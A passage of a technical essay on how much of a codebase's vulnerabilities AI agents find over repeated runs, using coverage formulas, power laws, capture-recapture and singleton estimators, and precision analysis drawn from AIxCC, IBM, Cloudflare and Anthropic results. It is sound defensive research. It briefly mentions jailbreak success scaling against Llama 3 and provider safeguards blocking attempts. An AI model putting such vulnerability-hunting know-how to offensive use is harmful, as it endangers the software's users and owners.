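The optimistic totals above depend heavily on all 20 vulnerabilities being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that the agent finds each of 10 vulnerabilities with probability 0.6 in each run and can't find the other 10. The average probability is still 0.3.

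A third possibility is a smooth spread of difficulties. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a spread of probabilities, and its two parameters control how much weight lies near 0 and near 1. Beta(0.3, 0.7) also has a mean of 0.3. In this case 43% of the vulnerabilities have less than a 10% chance of discovery per run, 22% have less than a 1% chance, and 8% have more than a 90% chance. The expected share still missing after k passes is the product

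(0.7/1) × (1.7/2) × (2.7/3) × … × ((k − 0.3)/k)

which is 0.466 for k = 5. The three cases compare as follows:

| Passes | All at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 | Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 41% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 53% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 62% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 81% |

After ten passes, the owner of the example codebase has found about 19 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the first case, 10 in the second and 12 in the third. Reaching 90% coverage takes 7 passes in the first case and about 900 in the third, and is impossible in the second.

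Pass@1 alone cannot predict coverage. A defender who puts a published pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gets the highest coverage consistent with that rate, because any spread in difficulty among the vulnerabilities lowers actual coverage. At the other extreme, an agent with a pass@1 of 30% always finds the same 30% of the vulnerabilities and never finds the rest, so coverage stays at 30% however often the search is repeated. After ten runs, a pass@1 of 30% is compatible with anything from 30% to 97% coverage.

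A second pass separates the first case from the other two but barely separates those two from each other. Their curves cross between the third and fourth passes. A second pass also shows how much its findings overlap with those of the first pass, which helps estimate how many vulnerabilities remain unfound.

### What repeated runs have found

Some published results look a lot like the second case. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) had an agent try to reproduce 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. It succeeded on 56 in the first run, 52 in the second, and 63 in at least one of the two. Later runs repeated only the failures. The third run added one success and the rest added none, for a total of 64.

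The results fit a split in difficulty better than a uniform 54% success rate across all 100 vulnerabilities. Under the split, the agent could reproduce 64 of them, with a success rate of about 84% on each, and could not reproduce the other 36. Two runs would then reproduce 62 and three would reproduce 64, compared with 79 and 90 if all 100 were equally hard. A real search may level off less sharply, though, because reproducing a known vulnerability is easier than finding an unknown one.

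The results of Simecek and colleagues suggest a broader spread of success rates across vulnerabilities. A single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four, or roughly 36% of the 95 vulnerabilities. If all the vulnerabilities had been equally hard to find, four passes would have found about 80% of them, but the actual average was 53%. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability, it did so in only one, two or three of its four passes, so many vulnerabilities had success rates far from both 0 and 1.

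Repeated runs add less coverage when the flaws are easy to recognise. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk scanned small JavaScript projects five times with each of several models. The models made 158 distinct findings that matched a finding from Snyk's own scanner, and 134 of these (85%) appeared in all five runs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an intermediate effect from repeated runs. Depending on the model, an average run found about 68 to 91% of the vulnerabilities that the model found in two runs combined.

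*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that turns past security fixes into 1,033 detection rules. Ordinary software locates every place in a new codebase that matches a rule, and agents then judge whether each match is a real flaw. Ten identical runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run. Three runs produced 75.8% of the 243, and five produced 85.7%. These percentages are shares of what the ten runs found together, so they leave out any flaws that all ten missed, which can be most of the flaws that matter.

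Of 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, only 5 became candidates for the agents to examine. The matching step gives the same result every time, so the other 16 have a success rate of zero no matter how many runs are made. To find them, someone would have to write new rules or drop the filter.

### Where power laws come from

Researchers saw similar slow growth on other tasks before anyone used agents to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. The share of problems solved at least once often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to repair, one model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On contest programming problems, a much weaker model went from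 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of those contest problems in the same number of attempts.

Coverage grows surprisingly slowly with repeated runs. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But Brown and colleagues found that across a whole set of problems, the shortfall in coverage shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference by the variation in difficulty across problems.

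In the third case, 100 passes will almost certainly find any vulnerability with a success rate of 10%, but one with a success rate of 0.1% still has a 90% chance of being missed. The vulnerabilities that remain are mostly those with success rates below about 1%. These make up 22% of the total in the Beta case, and the exact formula gives 19% of the total still missing. After 1,000 passes, the remaining vulnerabilities are mostly those with success rates below about 0.1%, and about 10% of the total are missing. Each tenfold increase in passes roughly halves the number missed.

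Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, the share still missing falls like k^(−b) for large k if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. For a Beta(α, β) distribution, b equals α, so the missing share in the third case falls like k^(−0.3). The other two cases don't produce power laws. With equal difficulties, the missing share falls exponentially, and in the half-and-half case it stays at 50%. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues had seen success grow faster than any power law when they tried to jailbreak Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that every harmful prompt had worked within the available attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the curve.

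The shape of the curve depends on the hardest vulnerabilities, which take many runs to measure. If an agent finds a vulnerability in 1% of runs, there is a 90% chance that ten runs will all miss it, and the results will then look the same as for a vulnerability the agent can never find. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by fitting a distribution to the number of successes on each task and extrapolating from it. This works for a benchmark, which has a list of tasks, but a defender has no list of the vulnerabilities to be found.

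### Two older models of bug discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, applied the same coverage formula to fuzzing, with bugs in place of vulnerabilities and random inputs in place of runs. They tested two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They reported that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines. To find more bugs in the same time, the number of machines must grow exponentially with the number of additional bugs, for example by doubling for each new one.

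They simulated the larger numbers of machines by compressing the timescale of their recordings. This assumes that machines share all discoveries without overhead, so real clusters would do worse.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simulation in which as many bugs have a success rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of effort therefore brings the same number of additional bugs within reach. The law fails if all the bugs are equally hard to find or only one is left. It also describes progress only while the tool stays the same. They recommend building smarter fuzzers rather than adding machines, since even a small increase in the chance of discovery saves a great deal of computing.

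Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate of discovery directly. The number of new vulnerabilities per attempt after n attempts is

R = C × n^(−α)

where C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly discoveries dry up. Adding up the discoveries from attempt 1 to attempt N gives

S = C/(1 − α) × (N^(1−α) − 1)

If α is greater than 1, N^(1−α) shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at C/(α − 1), but if α is less than 1, the total keeps growing. Lohn and Jackson put α at 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers that mutate inputs at random, and at about 0.4 for the many people in bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. At α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts find about four times as many vulnerabilities. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that this growth can't continue forever in a finite program, but the bug-bounty participants showed no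 sign of running out of vulnerabilities to find.

The models are consistent with each other. At α = 1, the total grows with the logarithm of N, as in Böhme and Falk's law. The Beta case has an α of 1.3 after the first few passes, so it levels off very slowly. Böhme and Falk's fuzzers kept finding bugs for longer than they could have with an α of 2 to 4, perhaps because they build on inputs that have reached new code.

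The number of findings from the IBM system also grew almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of runs, rising by about 33 per doubling between the third and fifth runs and by 35 between the fifth and tenth. Some of that growth may be false alarms, which tend to vary more from run to run. In Snyk's test, half of the findings without a match in the reference set appeared in only one of the five runs.

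Anyone free to choose the target can avoid much of the slowdown by switching to another program, but the owner of a single codebase can't. Nikolić and Jain (2024) note in *Fuzzing at Scale* that the cost per bug rises the longer a fuzzer works on one program, and that spreading the effort across many finds bugs much more cheaply. They found 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs by running each of two fuzzers for three days on a 30-core machine.

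### Does security go to the bigger spender?

In April 2026, two programmers disagreed in public about whether more spending keeps producing more vulnerabilities. Drew Breunig argued that it does, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The argument has four steps:

1. Finding exploits is a search problem in which success is easy to verify, so it suits a model with a budget of millions of tokens.
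2. AISI gave several models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its 32-step network attack, at a cost of $12,500 per attempt for Claude Mythos Preview. None of them showed diminishing returns.
3. If more tokens keep producing exploits, the side that spends more finds more.
4. Defenders therefore have to spend more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on using them, and the market value of an exploit determines how much that is.

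Some cryptocurrencies use proof of work to decide who adds the next entry to the ledger. Computers guess numbers until a number passes a test, and only the amount of guessing matters. Breunig adds that the conclusion holds unless models reach diminishing returns.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, replied under the name antirez that this condition fails:

1. In proof of work, enough guesses are guaranteed to succeed eventually. Bugs come with no such guarantee.
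2. Repeated runs take different paths through the code, but the number of meaningfully different paths is limited, and the runs eventually exhaust them.
3. From then on, the ceiling is the intelligence of the model, and further runs add nothing.
4. The OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic showcased is an example. To find it, a model has to combine a missing check, a number that wraps around, and a branch of the code that should be unreachable. A weak model may name one of these, but it will never see how they fit together.
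5. Better models, and earlier access to them, will therefore decide who wins.

Proof of work is the case of the coverage formula where every attempt has the same small chance of success. Breunig's third step requires every p_i to be above zero, but antirez says some are exactly zero for a given model.

Breunig's evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single target. AISI varied the length of attempts on one prepared network and counted how many steps the models completed. Longer attempts got further along an existing route, and Mythos Preview completed the whole route in 3 of 10 attempts, a success rate of around 0.3 on that target. These results can't show how difficulty varies across many vulnerabilities, which the third step of the argument depends on.

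The evidence for antirez's "never" is also limited. In the Semgrep test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs on the isolated function, but eight misses are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%. In Fort's test, one of the eight small models recovered the full chain of reasoning, although it was given the right function and a hint. For most budgets, however, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is no different in practice from zero.

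### More runs, bigger budgets or better models

Cloudflare's first bug-finding system was a set of instructions for auditing one repository in one session, with separate agents to map the code, attack it and check the findings. A single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and the bugs it found tended to be simpler. Cloudflare reports that re-runs keep finding new bugs, so its searches had not reached a fixed limit on what they could find.

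With a pass@1 of 0.3, one pass finds 31% of what ten passes find if all vulnerabilities are equally hard, 60% in the half-and-half case, and 49% in the Beta case. "About half" fits the Beta case best, but it would also fit a codebase where every vulnerability has a success rate of 0.5. The tendency towards simpler bugs is better evidence that success rates vary between vulnerabilities.

In Cloudflare's later system, each additional pass costs about half as much as the initial hunt. An agent directs these passes at the cells that earlier runs left empty or thinly tested, which raises search coverage and gives the system another chance to find vulnerabilities it missed. Even at half the price, the cost per vulnerability would still rise if a second pass found only about a third as many vulnerabilities as the first, as a plain second pass does in the Beta case.

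Yang and colleagues tested larger budgets on much harder targets. Their benchmark contains 132 business-logic vulnerabilities, in which an ordinary operation breaks a rule specific to the application. For example, one vulnerability let a user with read-only access create an access token in an administrator's name. The best of six agent systems succeeded in 23% of its attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5.

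The researchers then took ten vulnerabilities that none of the six models had found with or without the source code. They raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50 and added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, on three of the ten vulnerabilities. Five of these finished within the old limits, so at most three needed the higher ones. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 attempts, including all 20 by Astra, the newest model in the test.

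The original six systems succeeded in 4 of 120 attempts on these vulnerabilities, and Sol succeeded in 4 of the 19 attempts that its provider didn't block. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a better model helped more than time and money did. Success rates were bound to be low, because 12 earlier attempts on each vulnerability had failed. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded three times on vulnerabilities that it had missed before, which supports trying again.

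Many of the longer attempts continued in the wrong direction. On n8n, Sol took 238 turns and spent $13.18, partly on trying 10,000 possible IDs one after another, and never submitted a candidate. A vulnerability in the login system Keycloak resembles antirez's example. In 12 attempts at it in the main test, agents repeatedly noticed both the feature that exchanges access tokens and the account of a disabled user, but never combined the two into the single request that would have exposed the flaw.

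Success rates also depend on what the agent knows. Yang and colleagues had removed product names from the software to stop models from recalling published flaws. On a subset of 20 vulnerabilities, restoring the names raised the share of successful attempts from 21% to 41%. For the file server Copyparty, successes rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12. Recalling an old advisory doesn't help an agent find an undiscovered flaw, but knowing how the product works may help, and a defender can give the agent that information.

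Switching models is another way to change the success rates. When different models search the same code, a vulnerability goes undetected only if all of them miss it, so combining them works well if one model tends to find what another misses. In the AISLE benchmark, one pass by each of the four leading models found 68 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 65 for four passes by the best model. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128.

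This favours antirez on what to do after the first few passes, although the ceiling rises as models improve. *SoK* (2026), a review with contributors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, finds that agents were discovering vulnerabilities in real software without human help before the restricted frontier models of 2026. Models with freely downloadable weights later reached comparable autonomy. A defender whose search has stopped finding vulnerabilities may therefore find more by repeating it with a newer model, and so may anyone else who has the code.

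## Estimating what share of the vulnerabilities has been found

A defender can count the vulnerabilities a search has found, but to calculate coverage they have to divide that count by the number of vulnerabilities present, which nobody knows. Companies therefore tend to publish only the count. *SoK* describes three vendors that shipped many times more fixes for their own code after scanning it, and notes that they counted the fixes they shipped, not the vulnerabilities that remained.

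Several methods can estimate coverage, but each relies on an assumption about the vulnerabilities that nobody has found. When that assumption is wrong, the estimate is usually too high.

### Planting known vulnerabilities

The most direct method is to put known vulnerabilities into the code and measure what share a search finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A working patch earned more points.

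DARPA has published two sets of results. Andrew Carney, the programme manager, presented the first on stage in August 2025 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The second is in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Planted | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage presentation | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| Corrected web page | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

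Only the denominator changed. According to an editor's note on the web page, the competition's administrator reviewed the count and arrived at 63. A DARPA podcast gives the older figure of 70. The page's main text also wrongly gives 68% as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that teams patched. The teams patched 43 vulnerabilities, which is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 they found.

DARPA doesn't explain what happened to the other seven vulnerabilities, but they were probably in five challenges that had no fuzzing harness, the small program that feeds test inputs into the code. Carney's slides list 53 challenges, while *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, a systematic study of the competition by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues, counts 48 because it leaves out those five. The AIxCC (2025) rules class such challenges as unscored research. If the seven vulnerabilities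 were in them, that would also explain why the number found stayed at 54. The study doesn't confirm this explanation.

The 86% is easy to misread in other ways. DARPA says the systems searched 54 million lines of code, but the 24 programs in the study add up to only about 9.6 million, not counting comments and blank lines. Wireshark has 4.9 million lines and appears in seven challenges, so DARPA seems to have counted the same code several times. For 30 of the 63 vulnerabilities, the systems received a code change of 163 to 1,407 lines that contained the flaw, so they didn't have to search the whole program.

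The 86% is also the combined result of all seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 43 correct proofs, so no single system found more than 68% of the planted vulnerabilities. The runner-up, built by the security company Trail of Bits (2025), found 28. Breakdowns explain part of the gap. The runner-up showed no activity after the third of the final's seven phases, and the third-placed system showed none after the fourth.

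### Do planted vulnerabilities resemble natural ones?

A score on planted vulnerabilities carries over to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Many of the planted ones were easy. Cen Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, without AI, and it found 34 of the 63. The organisers had made some of them easy on purpose, to test patching rather than discovery. A few were backdoors marked with the word "flag". In curl, a tool for transferring data, the organisers added an invented protocol containing a flaw that curl's maintainer calls "rather crude" in *AIxCC curl details* (2025).

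Accounts differ on where the vulnerabilities came from. Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) says they were often real historical flaws put back into the code. According to Cen Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' records, most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that AI models couldn't recall them from training data.

Not all of the planted vulnerabilities were easy to find. Two that no team found required the system to construct an input with cryptographic transformations. Teams also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 18 by DARPA's count and 25 by the study's. Nobody knows how many of these there were in total, so the share found can't be calculated.

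*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers on both planted and real bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In the 16 programs whose bugs the paper lists, the fuzzers found 828 of 978 planted bugs, or 85%. The same programs contained 50 real bugs from public vulnerability records, and the fuzzers found none of them.

The likely reason is that the main planting tool puts bugs in code that fuzzers reach easily, while most of the real bugs were elsewhere. The tool runs a program on an example input, records which code executes, and inserts bugs there. People wrote most of the AIxCC vulnerabilities by hand, and AI agents search differently from fuzzers, so the gap there is probably smaller. Still, it was possible to score 85% on planted bugs and zero on real ones.

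The number of vulnerabilities planted in each file also affects the estimate. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with one to nine vulnerabilities each. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 39% in C files that contained nine. Models tended to stop after finding a few. A defender who plants one vulnerability per file in otherwise clean code could therefore overestimate coverage of files with many vulnerabilities.

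Suppose the owner of the example codebase plants some vulnerabilities, and the agent finds each planted one with probability 0.6 per run but each of the 20 natural ones with probability 0.3. After two passes, the agent has found, on average, 84% of the planted vulnerabilities and 10.2 of the natural ones. If the owner assumes that 84% applies to both, they will conclude that the codebase had about 12 natural vulnerabilities and that two are left, when about ten are left.

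### Comparing two searches

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and making a second catch later. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and it works for vulnerabilities too. If one search finds n₁, another finds n₂, and m turn up in both, the estimated total is

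N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The method works without planted flaws. It assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a vulnerability found in the first is no more or less likely than any other to be found in the second.

In the example codebase, each pass finds 6 vulnerabilities on average. If all 20 are equally hard to find, an average of 20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8 turn up in both passes, and 6 × 6 / 1.8 gives the correct answer of 20. The other two cases from the previous section come out very differently:

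| Averages after two passes | All at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 | Beta(0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in both passes | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Found in total | 10.2 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Estimated number present | 20 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Estimated coverage | 51% | 84% | 88% |
| True coverage | 51% | 42% | 41% |

Both passes favour the same easy vulnerabilities, so they agree more often than independent searches would. The formula treats the agreement as a sign that little is left to find. When the same agent makes both passes, the estimate comes out at about

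N × (average of p)² / (average of p²)

When some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, the average of the squared probabilities of finding them is larger than the square of the average probability, so the estimated total is too low. This bias disappears if one of the two searches is equally likely to find every vulnerability. It reverses if the searches target different kinds of vulnerability. For example, a search for memory errors and a search for missing permission checks would find almost none of the same vulnerabilities, so the estimated total would be far too high.

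The estimate is very noisy when the numbers are small. Even if all the vulnerabilities are equally hard to find and each pass finds exactly 6, the number found in both passes varies by chance. In 31% of cases it is 1, which gives an estimate of 36, and in 19% it is 3, which gives 12. In 8% of cases it is zero, and the formula gives no answer.

Wu and colleagues ran the IBM system ten times under identical conditions on the image library Pillow, so the formula can be tested on real software. An average run reported 134 findings, and a second run added about 32 new ones, so the two had about 102 in common. From these figures, the formula estimates a total of 176. The ten runs together reported 243 distinct findings, so the estimate was far too low even for what this one system reported. These findings are unconfirmed, and some are surely false, but the formula fails as expected from the table.

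Using a different model for the second search barely reduced the overlap. A single run with OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini found 78% of what the much larger GPT-5.5 found, and 79% of what another gpt-5-mini run found. With GPT-5.5's 127 findings as the second search, the estimate is 172. Both models judged the same list of candidates, so neither could find a vulnerability missing from it. Models that choose where to look may overlap less. Cloudflare reports that different models find different subsets of the bugs in the same code.

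Comparing two runs therefore gives something closer to an upper limit on coverage. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 35 to 83% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that a model found across its two runs appeared in both, depending on the model. If both runs found the same number, the capture-recapture estimate of their combined coverage is 77 to 99%, though the true values are probably lower.

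A better second list is one that other people compile by other means. Wu and colleagues took an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and collected 64 vulnerabilities that its developers disclosed and fixed in later releases. They then ran five AI configurations on the old code:

| Configuration | Found of 64 |
|---|---|
| IBM system with gpt-5-mini | 33 (52%) |
| IBM system, both model versions together | 35 (55%) |
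| OpenAI's Codex scanner with GPT-5.5 | 22 (34%) |
| Anthropic's reference scanner with Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 (23%) |
| Visa's scanner with Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 (5%) |
| All five configurations together | 43 (67%) |

The share of the outside list that a search also found, m/n₂, directly estimates the search's coverage. The percentages come from IBM's test of its own system on one library, which counted a finding if it named the right file and function, even if it misdescribed the flaw. They are probably also too high because the list contains only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, and the hardest ones may still be undiscovered.

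The outside list also has to be long enough. Wu and colleagues first used nine vulnerabilities from Anthropic's disclosure programme, and Anthropic's scanner found none of them. A search with 23% coverage would miss all nine about 9% of the time.

### Findings that appear only once

When a search has many runs, the pattern of repeats across them gives more information than comparing only two runs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) took the statistics for analyzing this pattern from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the program.

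A species that has turned up exactly once is a singleton. According to the Good-Turing estimator, the chance that the next input will discover a new species is about

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of inputs so far. To see why, pick any one of the n inputs and pretend that it came last. It would have discovered something new only if no other input belonged to the same species, which means that its species is a singleton. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

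Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths were singletons, meaning that only one input had reached each of them, so about 7 in a million inputs should discover a new path, or one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths were singletons, which implies one new path every 15 minutes. The fuzzer's display showed only the time since the last new path. That was 18 minutes after 12 hours and 31 seconds after 24 hours, which would suggest that discovery was speeding up.

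The fuzzer found no crash all week. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the Good-Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. But this limit applies only to the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates, not to an input that an attacker builds by hand after studying the code.

A related estimator, Chao1, gives the total number of species. It adds to the number already found an estimate of the number unseen:

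unseen ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of species seen exactly twice. If many species have been seen once and few have been seen twice, there are probably many more that haven't been seen.

After 12 hours, this formula put the fuzzer's path coverage at 77.6% of an estimated 6,400 or so paths. After 24 hours, it gave 97.9% of about 5,200. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the first total was probably too high and the second was too low. True coverage after 24 hours was at most about 94%. This fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so its inputs aren't a fixed random sample, which complicates the estimate. Böhme still found the estimators reasonably accurate across six programs.

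The same formulas work for AI searches, with runs in place of inputs and findings in place of species. In the Pillow experiment, 55 findings appeared in only one of the ten runs, an average of 5.5 per run, so an eleventh run would probably add about five more. Using the version of Chao's formula for repeated runs, Wu and colleagues estimated that the system could report about 302 findings, which puts the coverage of the ten runs at 80%.

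They stress that 302 covers only what this set of rules can lead to and is not an estimate of the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow. Of the 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, the ten runs found 4, or 19%. Sixteen of the 21 never reached the agents, so the singletons give no information about them.

In the example codebase, five passes give an average estimate of 20 vulnerabilities if all are equally hard to find, 10 in the half-and-half case, and about 12 in the Beta case. The Beta estimate is better than the 9 from two passes, but it still implies 86% coverage when the actual coverage is 53%.

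Errors in the list of findings distort the estimate too. A false alarm that appears once looks like a rare vulnerability, and one-off reports were common in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. One flaw described in two ways can also count as two singletons. Both errors make coverage look too low, while merging different flaws makes it look too high. In one AIxCC program, five memory errors in the same function differed only by line number, and some systems failed to tell them apart. A scaffold that steers later agents away from earlier findings also violates the formulas' assumptions, because it deliberately suppresses repeats and a vulnerability can then be a singleton even if it is easy to find.

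### Tracking cells and re-runs

Cloudflare doesn't estimate what share of a codebase's vulnerabilities it has found, and calls any claimed recall figure "entirely speculative". Instead, it tracks how many combinations of code area and attack type its agents have searched and whether re-runs still find new bugs, both of which it can observe.

The grid starts with about ten built-in attack types, and the agent that maps a repository can add types specific to it. Cloudflare repeats its extra passes over thinly searched cells until they produce no more findings. The system also reruns any task that an agent finishes without finding anything. When engineers change a prompt, they test it on a repository reserved for testing and check whether the number of covered cells changes.

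Empty cells help Cloudflare decide where to search next, but a filled cell is weak evidence that no vulnerability remains there. Suppose agents have filled 90% of the cells, vulnerabilities are spread evenly across the grid, and a run finds each vulnerability in its cell with probability 0.3. Vulnerability coverage is then only 27%. The grid also has no cells for types of attack that neither the engineers nor the mapping agent thought of. In the wolfSSL test, none of the five configurations found a flaw in which the encryption code reuses a number it must use only once. None of IBM's rules described this flaw, because it involves a sequence of messages rather than a dangerous operation in one place.

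Cloudflare's re-runs keep finding new bugs, so it knows that its earlier runs missed some. If the re-runs stopped finding bugs, that wouldn't show that few remained. In the example codebase with equal difficulties, about 3.4 vulnerabilities remain after five passes, and a sixth pass finds one of them on average. In the half-and-half case, about ten remain, but a sixth pass has only about a 6% chance of finding anything new. The second codebase would look much cleaner despite having three times as many undiscovered vulnerabilities, until someone searched it with a better model or a different method.

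## False alarms and the share of findings that are true

The calculations so far have counted only an agent's true findings. A finding is any report that a vulnerability exists, correct or not, and an agent that searches 980 harmless files will report a vulnerability in a few of them. Precision is the share of findings that are true.

Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a run on a file without a vulnerability reports one anyway. With density d and success rate p, each run produces a true finding with probability d × p, as before, and a false one with probability (1 − d) × f. This gives

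precision = (d × p) / (d × p + (1 − d) × f)

If f is 5% in the example codebase, one pass produces 0.3 × 20 = 6 true findings and 0.05 × 980 = 49 false ones, so precision is 6/55, or 11%. Even with this low false-alarm rate per file, false alarms outnumber true findings by about eight to one because nearly all the files are harmless.

On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless files, the same agent would have a precision of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. A benchmark made up only of vulnerable files can't measure the false-alarm rate, f. The agent would have to cut f to 0.6%, or about one false alarm per 160 harmless files, to reach a precision of even 50% in the example codebase.

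### A second check

Suppose a second agent examines the 55 findings and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, 5.4 true and 2.45 false findings remain, and precision rises to 69%. The ratio of true to false findings increases by a factor of 0.9/0.05 = 18. The check also discards an average of 0.6 true findings, which lowers vulnerability coverage from 30% to 27%.

Another check with the same error rates would raise precision to 98%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the earlier ones. If one model wrongly flags a harmless piece of code, the next may well flag it too, as happened with the repaired FreeBSD function in Fort's test.

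Precision also falls as the owner fixes vulnerabilities. Each fix turns a vulnerable file into a harmless one, so the next pass has fewer vulnerabilities to find and slightly more files in which to raise false alarms. If all vulnerabilities are equally hard to find and the owner fixes every true finding that comes through, precision develops as follows:

| Pass | Without a second check | With the second check |
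|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 69% |
| 2 | 8% | 62% |
| 6 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 11% |

The agent is equally good in every row, but a team that judges it by its precision will think it is getting worse, because the fixes lower its precision. A list of findings that people have already dismissed would let the owner ignore repeats.

### Automatic checks

An automatic check confirms a finding without human judgment. For memory errors, the usual check is a detector such as AddressSanitizer, which adds a test to each memory access in a program and stops the program when an access is invalid. The agent has to supply an input that triggers the detector, which it can't do for a flaw that doesn't exist.

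These checks are almost perfect. When Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, they sent the browser's developers 112 reports, all of them true. That result is compatible with a true precision of 97% or more. They had also found no false positives in several hundred runs of Claude Mythos Preview on FFmpeg. With f this close to zero, precision stays high at any density, with almost none of the decline shown in the table above.

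Some of the memory errors the detector confirms are not vulnerabilities, as with the zlib crash described earlier. A rule that accepts only crashes also discards real vulnerabilities when the agent can't construct an input that causes a crash.

Logic errors have no such test. If a login function lets someone in without a password, the program never touches forbidden memory. It does what its code tells it to, but the code differs from what its owner intended. Carlini and colleagues note that they lose their near-perfect ability to validate findings when they look for these flaws, and that fuzzers struggle with them for the same reason.

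A working exploit is strong evidence for either kind of flaw, and it can keep people from wrongly dismissing a flaw after only reading the code. The FreeBSD flaw was exploitable, although it looked unexploitable at first because the operating system has a protection against overflows of that sort. The compiler setting in use applies that protection only to functions that contain arrays of characters, and this buffer was an array of integers. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false-positive rate partly to its skill at writing exploits.

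### Anthropic's validation figures

The largest published set of human checks comes from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives 23,019 findings by Mythos Preview, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202:

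| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

A precision of 90.6% across so many projects is impressive. Anthropic's earlier searches concentrated on memory errors, which the model can confirm automatically, so these may account for much of the high precision. Anthropic also says Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

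The update doesn't explain how Anthropic chose the 1,752 findings it assessed. In April, Carlini and colleagues described a process in which another run of the model first judged whether each report was "real and interesting", and the most severe reports then went to human checkers. If Anthropic still worked this way in May, the assessed findings were probably better than the 4,450 still waiting.

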